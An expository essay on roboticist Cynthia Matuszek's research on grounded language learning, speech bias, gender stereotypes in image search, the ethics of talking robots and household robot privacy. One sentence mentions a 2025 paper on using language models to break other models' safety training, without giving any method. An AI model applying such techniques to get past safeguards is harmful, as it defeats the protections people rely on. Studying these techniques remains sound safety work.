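# Cynthia Matuszek's views on robot ethics and responsible human-robot interaction

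## Who Cynthia Matuszek is and how robots learn language from people

Cynthia Matuszek is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), where she works on robots that learn language from the people around them. Many of her early papers, from the mid-2000s, are about Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that computers can reason with. She earned her doctorate at the University of Washington in 2014 under the roboticist Dieter Fox and the language researcher Luke Zettlemoyer. That autumn she joined UMBC and founded its Interactive Robotics and Language lab. In 2018 the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems named her to its "AI's 10 to Watch" list, according to the Allen School, the University of Washington's school of computer science. Her UMBC profile page, *Dr. Cynthia Matuszek*, lists robotics and ethics among her research interests, along with representation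 in STEM, and computer ethics among her teaching interests.

Matuszek's main field is human-robot interaction (HRI), which studies how people and robots communicate and work together. Much of her published work in the field touches on fairness and responsibility. She has a National Science Foundation CAREER project on robots, speech and "inclusive human spaces", she co-wrote a 2023 column on the ethics of robots that talk, and she has studied what happens when developers put a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, into a robot. The older technical problem underlying this work is how a robot learns what a word means.

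### Teaching a robot the word "lemon"

In grounded language learning, a robot learns what words mean by linking them to what its sensors perceive and what it does. A dictionary doesn't provide these links because it defines words using other words. Matuszek's short 2018 overview, *Grounded Language Learning*, uses the example of a lemon.

Suppose a person puts a lemon in front of the robot's camera and says "This is a lemon." One program turns the camera data into measurements of color and shape. Another, a semantic parser, turns the sentence into a formal expression that a computer can process. The robot then needs a classifier, a small program that outputs yes or no depending on whether the word "lemon" applies to an object. Every object that somebody has called a lemon is a positive example for training the classifier.

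A brand-new word is harder because it could name a color, a shape or something a camera does not register at all. A system that Matuszek and four colleagues built in 2012 created several competing classifiers for the new word, such as one that treated it as a color and another that treated it as a shape. When one of them described the objects well enough, the software kept it and discarded the others. The possible kinds of meaning were still fixed in advance, which Matuszek names as a limit of the method.

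Negative examples are scarce too, because people rarely describe an object by saying what it is not. The robot also cannot safely assume that an object lacks a property just because nobody mentioned it. A person who says "This is a lemon" has not denied that it is yellow. To find negative examples, Nisha Pillai and Matuszek pooled all the descriptions of each object and compared the pooled texts. If two objects had very different descriptions, one could serve as a negative example for the other. Classifiers trained this way were more accurate than classifiers trained on randomly chosen negatives.

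Later someone says "Get a lemon from the basket," a sentence the robot has never heard. The parser picks out the word, the robot runs the lemon classifier over everything in the basket, and it fetches an object for which the answer is yes. The underlying model in Matuszek's overview is a product of three probabilities. With letters chosen to match the plain words, it reads

P(m, d, g | s, v) = P(m | s) · P(d | v) · P(g | m, d)

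Here s is the sentence, m is its formal meaning, v is the camera data, d is a description of the scene, and g is the grounding, which matches words to things. Programmers train the first two terms separately, one on language and one on perception. The third term connects them, so that a reading of the sentence scores well only if it fits a reading of the scene. The robot can therefore use either the sentence or the camera data to resolve ambiguity in the other.

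A robot that learns language needs people to teach it by describing things, people to supply data in bulk, and people to use it and live with what it learned. These are often different people. The bulk data is needed because, by Matuszek's account, learning a concept often took hundreds of utterances, far more than the owner of a household robot would put up with. Matuszek writes that paid online workers or an image search will give the right answer almost every time for a word like "lemon", but only the owner can teach the robot what "my mug" means. So a household robot may have learned most of its vocabulary from strangers, and how well it serves its owner depends partly on how much the owner talks like them.

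### The case for building such robots

In *How robots could help bridge the elder care gap*, an article for general readers in The Conversation that UMBC reposted on August 29, 2017, Matuszek argues that robots could partly make up for a shortage of caregivers and let more people grow old at home. About 15 percent of Americans were 65 or older in 2016, and demographers expected the share to reach almost one in four by 2060. Demand for professional caregivers already far exceeded supply. She expects small, specialized devices like the Roomba vacuum cleaner rather than mechanical butlers, and a household could add them one at a time as its needs change.

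Some of the benefits she claims are nearly self-evident. A machine is available at three in the morning, and a daughter who doesn't have to mop the floor has more time to sit and talk. She presents others as guesses, such as that older people may feel they have lost less autonomy when they use a device than when they ask a person for help. That seems plausible as common sense, but she cites no study for it, and a person might instead feel more dependent among machines than among relatives. Language matters because the robots must be easy to use to provide any of these benefits, and most people already know how to talk.

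Matuszek says little about risks in the article. She concedes that robots of the time could not insert an IV or trim toenails, that some tasks would still need a human, and that a robot would never be the answer for some people. She also lists open questions, such as whether a robot has to convey emotion before people accept it, and says that robots can start helping before anyone has all the answers. She does not mention privacy, security or bias. She knew about at least the first two, since UMBC's *Publications* page for her lab includes a 2009 paper on security and privacy risks in household robots, with Tamara Denning as first author and Matuszek as second. Perhaps she left them out because the piece was short and upbeat. She forecast that robots would perform many elder-care tasks "within a decade", a period that ends in August 2027.

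Failures are also more serious when robots care for older people. A person who needs a robot's help to get out of a chair may have no alternative if it keeps misunderstanding them, whereas someone whose robot vacuum ignores a command can sweep the floor themselves.

### Two kinds of bias

Unequal performance, where a robot misunderstands some users more than others, is a different fault from stereotyping, where a system repeats a skewed picture of some group. A system can stereotype while working equally well for everyone who uses it. Testers look for unequal performance by comparing error rates between groups of users. To find stereotyping, they have to compare the system's output with what the group is actually like, and the people it misrepresents may never have used the system.

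Kay, Matuszek and Munson studied stereotyping in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). They use Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's broad definition of biased systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favor of others. They also point out that bias can be unintentional, since a search engine that accurately indexes skewed material will return skewed results.

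The idea came from a robotics lecture, according to UMBC's *Professor Matuszek's Research Highlighted in Various News Publications*, which reprints part of a Washington Post story. A colleague's slides showed researchers as "all guys, classic nerds" and a caretaker as a plump woman in a pink suit. This irked Matuszek, who wondered whether such pictures change what people believe.

The three authors ran four studies. In the first, they downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013, paid online workers to label the gender of the people shown, and dropped the searches that gave unusable pictures. That left 45 occupations to compare with US labor statistics. They estimated that for a job where half the workers were women, about 45 percent of the images would show women. They also found some evidence that the results exaggerated stereotypes, with male-dominated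 jobs looking more male than they were, though this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The gap was much larger for some jobs. *Who's a CEO?* (University of Washington, 2015) reports that women made up 27 percent of American chief executives but 11 percent of the people in the images, and 56 percent of authors but 25 percent of those in the images. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64 percent in the images and 50 percent in reality. For nearly half the jobs, though, the two figures were within five percentage points, and Kay said he was surprised at how good the results were.

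The proportion of men and women in the pictures is only part of the problem. In the second study, raters judged pictures that matched a job's usual gender to be more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. The researchers had noticed that many of the "female construction workers" were models in costume; as Matuszek told the university, "You get things that nobody would take as professional." They acknowledge that the ratings can't show how much of the difference came from bad pictures and how much from raters' prejudice. In the third study, people asked to pick an image for a business presentation tended to choose one that fit the stereotype, even after the researchers adjusted for how professional or attractive the person in it looked.

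The fourth study is the one newspapers picked up. Participants estimated what share of workers in a job were women, then estimated again two weeks later after looking at search results whose gender mix the researchers had manipulated. The press reported that the images determined 7 percent of the second opinion, which is easy to misread. In the regression, the share of women in the images had a weight of 0.07, and the participant's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.80. So a page showing only women, instead of only men, would raise the later estimate by about seven percentage points. Real pages are rarely that lopsided. The 16-point shortfall for chief executives would lower a viewer's estimate by about one point.

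The effect was small, and the Washington Post gave the number of participants as 21, which Matuszek acknowledged was too few for sweeping statements. Participants also gave their second estimates right after seeing the pictures, so nobody knows how long the shift lasted. To argue that it matters, Kay and colleagues rely on cultivation theory, an idea from television research that repeated exposure gradually shapes beliefs, but they did not test the effect of repeated exposure.

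They also did not tell search companies which of three options to choose: exaggerate the stereotype, match the real workforce, or show men and women equally. They asked only that designers know what their systems are doing. Matuszek went a little further on her own. "It's part of a cycle," she told the Post, in which perceptions affect search results and the results affect perceptions. The fourth study supports the claim that results affect perceptions. The evidence that perceptions affect results is weaker. People did prefer stereotyped pictures, but the researchers did not investigate why Google's results were skewed.

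Later work mostly agrees with the study. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) reported that men were overrepresented in most of the jobs examined. *An Image of Society* (2021) repeated the comparison and found that women made up 42 percent of the images for a field that was half female, "little improvement" on the 2015 data. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested the finding on beliefs more rigorously in *Online images amplify gender bias*, which had 423 people look up occupations on Google. Those who searched for images had stronger gender associations afterward than those who searched for news text, though the difference was again modest.

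Image generators can do worse than search did. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. Averaged over all the jobs, the share of women in each version's pictures was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the real workforce. The newest version did best, but the third was worse than the two before it. In a small test on five jobs, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was less skewed, with 68.5 percent men compared with 84.5 percent for the Stable Diffusion models. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) covers six open-weight generators, all of which drew every nurse as a woman and most surgeons as men.

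This matters for robots because of the shortcut in Matuszek's 2018 overview, which is to learn a word from an image search. That works fine for "lemon", but a robot that learned "nurse" or "construction worker" the same way would also learn the stereotype.

### Which positions are Matuszek's own

Matuszek wrote very little of this work alone. dblp's *Cynthia Matuszek*, an index of computer science publications that runs to February 2026, lists two works with no co-author: her dissertation and the 2018 overview, which she also gave as an invited talk. The elder-care article, which is not in that index, is a third. She is first author of several technical papers from her Washington years, including the 2012 paper on learning new words, and of a three-page conference piece on LLMs in HRI from 2024. She is second author of the image search paper, after Kay, and of the 2023 ethics column and the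 main LLM paper, after the roboticist Tom Williams. She is last author of many papers with her students, as the head of a lab usually is in computer science.

Author order gives a rough idea of who led the work but not of who held which opinion. A position in a joint paper therefore belongs to all its authors, and only Matuszek's solo texts and remarks to the press can safely count as her own views. No title in the index concerns catastrophic AI risk. The closest is a 2025 paper, with Samuel Nathanson as first author, on using language models to break other models' safety training.

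## Whose speech robots learn from and whom they fail to understand

Matuszek's main work on whose speech robots learn from is her CAREER project, which the National Science Foundation funds with nearly $550,000 over five years. According to UMBC's report of April 15, 2022, the project is based on the view that because robots are moving into health care, education and elder care, they should learn to interact "naturally and equitably" with the people there. On this view, robots are of limited use if only technology experts can operate them, and they should learn from speech that the lab gathers from a demographically diverse population.

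UMBC's *Prof. Cynthia Matuszek receives prestigious NSF CAREER award* quotes the project's description: "too many machine learning systems work poorly for people from under-represented groups." The robots would learn directly from speech, using their sensors to narrow down what a speaker could mean.

The arguments about experts and fairness are more closely connected than is clear from the announcements. Plain speech lets people without technical training control a robot, but if speech is the only option, anyone the robot mishears cannot control it at all.

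UMBC's publication list, which stops in 2024, credits five papers to the project's grant. Two are about security filters that treat speakers unequally, one compares a building task in virtual reality and in the real world, and two are about the ethics of talking robots and the use of LLMs in them. No title in dblp's index up to February 2026 mentions the planned speech dataset. The closest is a 2023 student abstract on collecting language data in virtual reality. The grant runs until about 2027, so the dataset may still appear.

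### The speech the lab already had

Kebe, Higgins and colleagues released the GoLD dataset in December 2021, before the grant, in *A Spoken Language Dataset of Descriptions for Speech-Based Grounded Language Learning*. They showed online workers pictures of 207 household objects, from lemons to pill cutters, and collected 16,500 spoken descriptions from 552 people.

Annotators listened to the speakers and labeled their perceived gender (271 men, 274 women, 7 undetermined) and whether they had an accent other than mid-American (279 did). The speakers did not label themselves. The accent label is only yes or no, which would put a Glaswegian and a native speaker of Mandarin in the same group. The paper acknowledges the limits of the gender labels and offers the data as a test-bed for studies of bias.

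One such study followed within weeks. Robots that accept speech usually pass it through an off-the-shelf recognizer and learn from the transcript, so they inherit every word the recognizer gets wrong. Kebe, Richards and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, left out the transcript. Their software turned each recording and each picture into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and training moved matching points together. For an item a, a match p and a mismatch n, training reduces

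L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.4, 0)

where d is the distance between two points. The value reaches zero once the mismatch is at least 0.4 farther away than the match. For "I am seeing a white mug", the match could be a picture of that mug and the mismatch a picture of an apple.

Learning from raw speech worked better for accented speakers than learning from transcripts, and Kebe, Richards and colleagues report that general performance held steady or improved. In the dataset paper, however, raw speech scored 0.83 on F1, a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, while transcribed speech scored 0.94. Dropping the transcript may therefore help the people whom speech recognizers serve worst but, depending on the setup, lower accuracy for everyone else.

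The lab has also studied languages other than English, though only briefly. Caroline Kery, Francis Ferraro and Matuszek tried a grounded language system on Spanish in 2019. A second paper that year dealt with systems that do not depend on a particular language, and a 2021 paper measured the complexity of descriptions in several languages.

### Forty-nine words

Many newer robots learn from far bigger collections that other laboratories assembled. They run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) audits the instructions in five datasets used to train or test such models. Matuszek is sixth of the paper's seven authors. Four of the datasets (RT-1, BRIDGE, TacoPlay and Language Table) come from the widely used Open X-Embodiment collection, and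 the fifth, LIBERO, is a simulated benchmark. For comparison, the paper also examines two robotics datasets with more emphasis on language, ALFRED and SCOUT, and three sets of instructions for training language models, including the human-written OASST2.

They measured diversity in three ways. For wording, they counted repeated instructions and distinct words, and measured how much a file-compression program could shrink the text. For meaning, they converted sentences into numbers and counted how many independent dimensions it took to capture 95 percent of the variation. For structure, they compared grammatical patterns and looked for negations, conditions, loops and multi-step commands.

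| Dataset | Instructions | Distinct instructions | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 (0.02%) | 49 |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 (1.4%) | 1,189 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 (0.2%) | 74 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 (1.8%) | 928 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 (1.7%) | 79 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 (79.9%) | 2,627 |
| SCOUT | 23,000 | 8,795 (39.4%) | 1,631 |
| OASST2 | 42,000 | 39,301 (93.3%) | 35,445 |

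The percentages look worse than they are because these datasets pair the same command with many recorded attempts at the task. The word counts are more informative. RT-1's 49 words include "redbull", "rxbar", "7up", "pepsi" and "coke", but not "get", "bring", "put" or "take". RT-1 contains none of the content words in "Get a lemon from the basket".

The other measures gave mostly similar results. Compression shrank RT-1's text 118-fold and OASST2's less than threefold, and capturing the variation in meaning took 33 dimensions for RT-1 and 254 for OASST2. But when the team compared random pairs of sentences, the gap narrowed, and RT-1 scored about the same as ALFRED on shared wording. Negations and conditions each appear in fewer than 2 percent of commands, so robots get almost no training on requests like "give me the apple that is not rotten".

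It is still unclear how much this affects performance. Vision-language-action models usually build on language models trained on large amounts of text, so a robot trained on RT-1 may have learned the word "get" from that text. Wanna and colleagues cite work in which such robots have trouble with paraphrases, but they did not test whether narrow instructions are the cause. They also state that they studied repetitiveness, not demographic bias, so their audit can't show that any group is missing from the data. Most instructions in a dataset like RT-1 follow a template, which makes it hard to attribute their wording to any group of speakers.

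To remedy this, they suggest having LLMs paraphrase existing commands, prompting annotators for more varied wording, and collecting more dialogue as SCOUT did, with the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person supplies abilities that the robot appears to have. Paraphrasing is the cheapest, but it would add a language model's phrasing rather than that of the people who will use the robot. Collecting dialogue from real people seems to fit Matuszek's stated goal better.

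### A filter that refuses some people's commands

A robot can also fail people even when it knows the words they use. In *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*, Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023) describe a hypothetical factory or warehouse where workers give spoken commands to a robotic machine. An attacker could alter a sound slightly so that the machine mishears it, and a wrong movement could injure somebody. The manufacturer therefore adds a filter that refuses any command that looks like an attack. Nobody tests the filter on a varied group of workers, and it wrongly refuses genuine commands from men in their twenties with Indian accents as attacks.

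The authors call this false rejection. Any filter of this kind has a setting, α, that makes it stricter or more lenient, so a single refusal rate would depend on where the manufacturer put it. They add up the rates over all the settings instead. In plain notation, the score for a group s is

F(s) = ∫ r(s, α) dα, from α = 0.001 to α = 1

where r(s, α) is the share of the group's genuine commands that the filter refuses at setting α. The range is almost exactly 1 wide, so F(s) is nearly the same as the group's average refusal rate. The parity gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest scores. Testers don't need to stage an attack to measure it, which makes it cheap to check.

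To compare groups, the researchers chose two datasets of recordings whose speakers had reported their own age, gender and accent. Much earlier work on fairness and security had used software that guesses gender from faces, often checked against labels from strangers. Richards and colleagues regard that task as biased in itself. Recognizing speech commands doesn't involve guessing gender, because the robot has to recognize "yes" whoever says it.

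AudioMNIST contains recordings of 60 people saying the digits from 0 to 9. Most are men in their twenties with German accents, and every speaker appears in both the training and the test data. Common Voice Clips is larger, with 15,115 training recordings and 7,640 test recordings of 13 short words (the digits, "yes", "no" and "hey"). Its test data may include speakers who are not in the training data. The training set is 71 percent male, 47 percent of the dataset has a United States accent, and 42 percent of speakers are in their twenties. The training data contains 87 combinations of gender, age and accent, and the test data contains another 14 that are not in the training data.

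The study compares two filters. Neural rejection filters out recordings that are too unlike the recognizer's training data. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to a recording, classifies the noisy copy, and repeats this between 10 and 10,000 times. If the vote counts for the two most common answers are too close, it rejects the recording.

On Common Voice, neural rejection had a parity gap of 0.014 for gender, 0.101 for age and 0.273 for accent. Averaged over the settings, it refused about 27 more of every 100 genuine commands from the accent group it refused most than from the one it refused least. With randomized smoothing, the accent gap fell from 0.178 to 0.003 as the number of noisy copies rose, the age gap from 0.119 to 0.004, and the gender gap from 0.069 to 0.002. At 1,000 copies, all three gaps were smaller than with neural rejection.

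The paper also covers adversarial training, a defense that doesn't use a filter. Developers mix attacked recordings into the training data so that the recognizer learns to label them correctly. The researchers trained 40 versions of their recognizer on each dataset, discarded those that only guessed, and checked which defenses were associated with equal protection under attack. With AudioMNIST's known users, adversarial training was associated with more equal protection across accents and ages. With Common Voice's unknown users, it was associated with less equal protection for every kind of group, most of all for age. These are correlations across a few dozen models, so they are suggestive at best. If they hold up, adversarial training could benefit a robot that serves one household but would be unfair in a hospital lobby.

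### How far the argument holds

The strongest result is that the filter can be unfair. A developer who reports only overall accuracy would miss a 27-point gap that a simple test can find. The recommendation to use randomized smoothing is weaker. With more noisy copies, close votes become rarer, so the filter refuses fewer people in every group. On Common Voice, its average refusal rate fell from 11.6 percent to 0.1 percent, which leaves little room for differences between groups. Richards and colleagues leave to future work the question of how many real attacks each filter would have stopped at those settings.

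The two filters' settings also use different scales. The setting is a minimum resemblance score in neural rejection and a threshold for a statistical test in randomized smoothing, so averages over the two ranges aren't very comparable. By this measure, neural rejection refused about a third of all genuine commands on Common Voice, which suggests that the average includes settings no manufacturer would choose. The gap at a sensible setting could be smaller or larger than 27 points.

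Making the recognizer fairer also takes more computing time, since each spoken command might need 1,000 passes through it. The authors note that these passes can run in parallel, but they did not measure the delay. Their recognizer was a small network for 13 words, and it is unknown whether the same gaps appear in the much larger models that modern robots need to transcribe whole sentences. They also measured accent, age and gender separately, so there is no figure for the young men with Indian accents in the example.

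The most awkward finding for the CAREER project is that the benefit of collecting diverse speech depended on which filter came after it. If a filter refuses unfamiliar voices, adding recordings from a group should reduce how often it refuses that group. Under randomized smoothing, accent groups with more training data did have fewer refusals, with a correlation of −0.652. Under neural rejection, the correlation was −0.044 for accent, which is almost none, and −0.318 for age, a weak link in the expected direction.

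Other research suggests that diverse training data helps but isn't enough. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), summarizing earlier work, notes that more variety in standard training speech improved recognition of diverse speakers. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) tested a fix they had built for a speech model, both whole and with parts removed. The complete fix cut the accent gap on their measure from 0.041 to 0.019. Two components contributed to this reduction. The gap was 0.029 without demographically balanced training batches, and 0.034 without the component that separates what a person says from how the voice sounds. Matuszek's plan to gather diverse speech looks right as a first step, but her own research group's results are a reason to test every later component on each group of speakers as well.

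### Accent gaps in current systems

The 2023 recognizers were tiny and are now old. The problem persists in newer models, though in ordinary recognition it is smaller than the 27-point figure might suggest. Shamsaie and Modarressi put spoken comprehension questions to two current voice models. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8 percent correctly for General American voices and 88.1 percent for Mandarin-accented ones. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 94.6 and 89.8 percent. Scores for Indian- and Spanish-accented voices fell in between. Both models gave almost twice as many wrong answers for Mandarin-accented voices as for General American ones.

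The voices in that test were synthetic and all came from one Google speech generator, so some of the gap could reflect how the generator imitates accents. Synthetic voices did allow every speaker to say exactly the same text, which is rarely possible with real recordings. Tests with real people also found a gap. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), recognizers from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM got an average of 15 percent of words wrong for white speakers from the Pacific Northwest, 20 percent for African American speakers, 21 percent for Yakama speakers and 23 percent for ChicanX speakers. The choice of product mattered as much as the speaker's group. Amazon's recognizer got 13 percent of words wrong for ChicanX speakers, a lower rate than Apple's, Google's or IBM's had for white speakers.

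*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) also gives some support to the 2023 study's ranking, in which bias was worst for accent and mildest for gender. In the software it covers, which transcribes individual speech sounds, the gaps by accent and ethnicity were the most robust, while gender made little difference.

The best counterargument comes from a robotics paper. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) tested four leading speech recognizers on eight collections of difficult speech, with human-robot interaction in mind. Accented speech was among the easier kinds, with word error rates of 6 to 11 percent, and the recognizers did best when people read from a script. Error rates were 19 to 31 percent for noisy recordings, 26 to 32 percent for speech from people with cerebral palsy or ALS, and 33 to 58 percent for recordings of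 dementia patients and a comparison group. For children with a cleft lip and palate, the rates went well above 100 percent because the recognizers added words nobody had said, especially when the child had said only one.

That matters for Matuszek's elder-care case, since robots mostly hear short commands and many of the people she hopes to help are old or ill. The 2023 study has age groups but no labels for disability or illness. Based on these numbers, if a developer could collect only one more kind of speech for a care robot, impaired speech would be a better choice than accented speech.

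### Who takes part in the research

People also need to be able to build and study such robots, and few can afford to. *Dialogue with Robots* (Kennington, Alikhani and colleagues, 2024) presents three proposals from an April 2023 workshop. Apart from the three organizers, its 23 authors are listed alphabetically, so Matuszek's place in the list doesn't show what she contributed.

The first proposal is a shared online collection of syllabi, slides, code and assignments. Students in this field need to learn robotics, language processing, dialogue systems and human-robot interaction, but few universities teach all four. The suggested curriculum includes bias, accessibility and how to measure harm in conversations with robots.

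The second is an affordable benchmark, a common test on which groups can compare their robots. It would have a virtual version for researchers without hardware and a physical one with cheap, 3D-printable objects. Five teams would try it first, with free materials. The organizers would choose them partly for their experience in the field, which makes sense for finding faults but is an odd start for broadening participation. A focus on underrepresented communities is listed only as an optional property of the benchmark. The authors say that it should cover safety and bias, but they don't require teams to report results by group of speakers, a step the 2023 security study would support.

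The third is research on smaller language models that can run on a robot's own hardware and learn from little data. The authors estimate that training PaLM, the Google model behind one robot system, cost roughly $20,000 an hour, which is more than most universities can afford. They also want research on reducing bias and supporting people with diverse needs. They warn that a biased model does the most harm when its users belong to underrepresented groups, such as autistic children, with whom researchers in the field often work. Small models could let more laboratories take part, but a model trained on less data may be exposed to fewer ways of speaking. The paper does not discuss how to train a model on little data and still cover varied speech.

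## What changes ethically when a robot can talk

A robot that talks raises problems beyond those of speech recognition, because people may believe it, take offense at it or find that it has repeated something private. *Voice in the Machine* (2023), a four-page column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, covers these problems. Matuszek wrote it with Tom Williams of the Colorado School of Mines, Kristiina Jokinen, Raj Korpan, James Pustejovsky and Brian Scassellati, so its positions are joint.

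### A body and a voice

Williams and colleagues argue that a physical body makes people more trusting and compliant, and that speech makes a machine seem more human and more intelligent. A talking robot has both a body and a voice, unlike a silent robot or a smart speaker. They conclude that people will listen to a talking robot even when it has no competence in the subject. They expect this overtrust, which means relying on a robot more than its abilities justify, to go "far beyond" what smart speakers or virtual agents produce. They also think people will trust the robot's morals, which would let it change what people regard as right.

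They cite no source for either premise, and the evidence on the effect of a robot's body is mixed. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, describe a review of 65 studies in which a physical body generally improved people's opinion of an agent. In healthcare, people trusted robots more than tablets and followed their instructions more. But one study found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, and another found none between a robot and a smart speaker. However, people in the speaker study were more willing to keep using the robot after it failed, which is arguably closer to overtrust than a high trust rating is.

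Physical presence can also affect trust without making a robot seem more capable. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), a participant who worked with real robots trusted them most of the time because "they're in the room, physically", while people in the virtual version based their trust on results. Yet people who worked with real robots often described them as limited tools.

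In *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, Jackson and Williams cite research in which people expected talking robots to be more socially aware than mute ones. They also cite a study with a contrary result, in which people attributed about the same degree of moral agency to various social machines, including robots.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion might still be false, because a body and a voice could each add a little trust without having any special effect together. To find out, researchers would have to compare a talking robot with both a silent robot and a smart speaker, and the column cites no such experiment.

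### How far people trust robots

People sometimes trust robots too much, and Seaborn (2024) reviews several cases in *Bots against Bias*. In one, Robinette, Howard and Wagner staged a fire with fake smoke and alarms, and 95 percent of participants followed a robot's directions, even when it had made mistakes or staff had told them it was broken. In another, at a university dormitory, 40 percent of people who were alone and 70 percent of those in groups let a robot follow them in. As Seaborn describes them, neither study compared talking robots with silent ones.

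She also describes a 2013 experiment with the opposite result. Interviewers gave participants false details about a made-up crime, and the human interviewer misled them more than the robot did. The researchers warned that participants may have had a low opinion of that robot.

A more recent test is closer to Matuszek's elder-care case. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people videos of a talking robot that manages a family's medicines. The robot says it is time for the 4 p.m. dose, but the user remembers 5 p.m. Of the 166 participants who chose one of those times, 68 percent chose the robot's. Some did so even though they suspected a malfunction or thought somebody had changed its settings.

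Wang and colleagues call this a tendency toward overtrust, but it's hard to be sure that it is. The memory belonged to a fictional user, and a machine that keeps a written schedule may well be more reliable than a person's recollection. The researchers also did not test whether people would defer just as readily to a phone reminder, and the column's argument depends on that comparison.

### Influence

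The column's main example is a robot that hears a sexist remark. If it responds weakly or not at all, people may conclude that the remark wasn't serious or even that the robot approves.

In the study cited for this kind of influence, *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Jackson and Williams showed 58 online participants videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a room with two computers. In one version a person asked the robot to inspect "the computer", and in the other the person asked it to knock "the computer" over. Both times the robot asked whether to do this to the one on the left or the one on the right. Before and after watching, participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer. Ratings rose about one standard deviation more among those who saw the second version, a large effect.

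The robot's question came from a common shortcut in dialogue software. The program asks for clarification as soon as it detects an ambiguous command, before any other part of the software has checked whether the command is acceptable. The robot can therefore seem willing to do something it would later refuse.

The experiment has a serious gap, which Jackson and Williams acknowledge. No group heard the human's request to knock over a computer without also hearing the robot's question, so the request alone may have caused the whole change. Participants only filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers didn't test whether a person or a voice assistant such as Siri would have had the same effect.

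The closest evidence on sexism involves people rather than robots. *The subtle spreading of sexist norms*, a post on the Groningen psychology blog Mindwise, describes a video of a student discussion in which a man says that women lack natural leadership qualities. Viewers thought the group's norms were more sexist when the conversation flowed on smoothly than when a silence of about 3.5 seconds followed the remark. If robots affect people in the same way, carrying on with the task would be the worst response, and a robot that failed to recognize the remark would do just that. But people may be less likely to read approval into a machine's behavior than into a person's.

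The authors also see an opportunity, since a robot that responds carefully could make clear that sexism is serious. *We Don't Ask Such Things*, by Mott, Smith and colleagues, gives some support for this. Its 200 online participants watched short videos of a robot responding to improper requests, such as helping someone cheat or bully a teammate. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the two direct styles of response at 5.2 and 5.1 for likely effectiveness, a chummy, informal style at 4.6, and vague hints at 4.1. They also found the direct styles more appropriate. These ratings are opinions, and nobody measured whether a rebuke changed anyone's behavior. Williams co-authored both this study and the one about the computers, so replication by another laboratory would help.

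About 20 participants raised concerns about data and surveillance, including whether the robot would report the incident to a supervisor. A robot can object to improper remarks only if it is listening for them, so reducing the risk of bad influence may increase the risk to privacy.

### Identity

According to Williams and colleagues, people assign a robot a gender and a race based on its body and voice, and they carry their biases into the interaction. They judge a robot's harshness by the gendered standards they apply to human politeness. Designers who give service robots female traits also make a claim about who should do such work. Unless designers pay attention to this, Williams and colleagues expect the default robot to reflect what they call "white heteropatriarchy", a social order centered on white, straight men.

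The authors doubt that making robots neutral is a realistic remedy, because people apply gendered and racial norms to almost any speech. Seaborn is somewhat more hopeful. She and Peter Pennefather reviewed the research but could conclude little from it, partly because researchers had assumed that their robots were neutral. Promising approaches include using fewer humanlike cues, mixing masculine and feminine ones, choosing neutral names, and changing a robot's gender over time. She also warns that when a robot hides someone's identity, people may assume that the person is male.

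The evidence on race is thin as well. In a pilot study that Seaborn describes, respondents watched either a black or a white version of a small robot make emotional gestures, and the color had no significant effect. The researchers hadn't checked whether people saw the robot as having a race, and they didn't test the effect of voice.

Contradicting stereotypes may be a better goal for robot design than neutrality. Seaborn cites an experiment by Song-Nichols and Young in which children's gender stereotypes weakened after they met robots that contradicted the stereotypes and strengthened after they met robots that conformed to them. This supports the column's claim that a robot's design can affect how people see each other.

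The authors also object to robots that try to recognize whether a user is male or female. They argue that such a design amounts to a political claim that gender is binary, and that the robot spreads this claim whenever it uses a gender label. A wrong label can also be traumatic. They cite a 2021 paper by Scheuerman and colleagues on software that assigns gender to faces.

Robots sometimes do need to know a person's gender. A robot that greets people in Spanish has to choose between "bienvenido" and "bienvenida", and developers can't compare error rates for men and women without knowing each user's gender. Asking people solves most of this, and Matuszek's 2023 security study relied on self-identified labels.

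### Privacy, from 2009 to 2023

Matuszek worked on household robot privacy before she published her first paper on robots that follow spoken or written directions. In *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots*, Denning, Matuszek and colleagues (2009) examined three products they had bought in 2008. The WowWee Rovio was a mobile webcam for adults, advertised for tasks such as "visiting" elderly relatives. The Erector Spykee was a toy spy robot for children, with a camera and a microphone. The WowWee RoboSapien V2 was a toy humanoid that could grip small objects but couldn't transmit video.

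Outsiders could detect a Rovio or a Spykee in a home. Both robots protected login details, sound and video poorly, and people nearby could easily miss the signs that somebody had connected. The researchers considered the risk that a stranger might watch a child in her bedroom quite serious. They found no meaningful way to misuse the RoboSapien alone, but showed that it could add to the danger from another robot in the same home.

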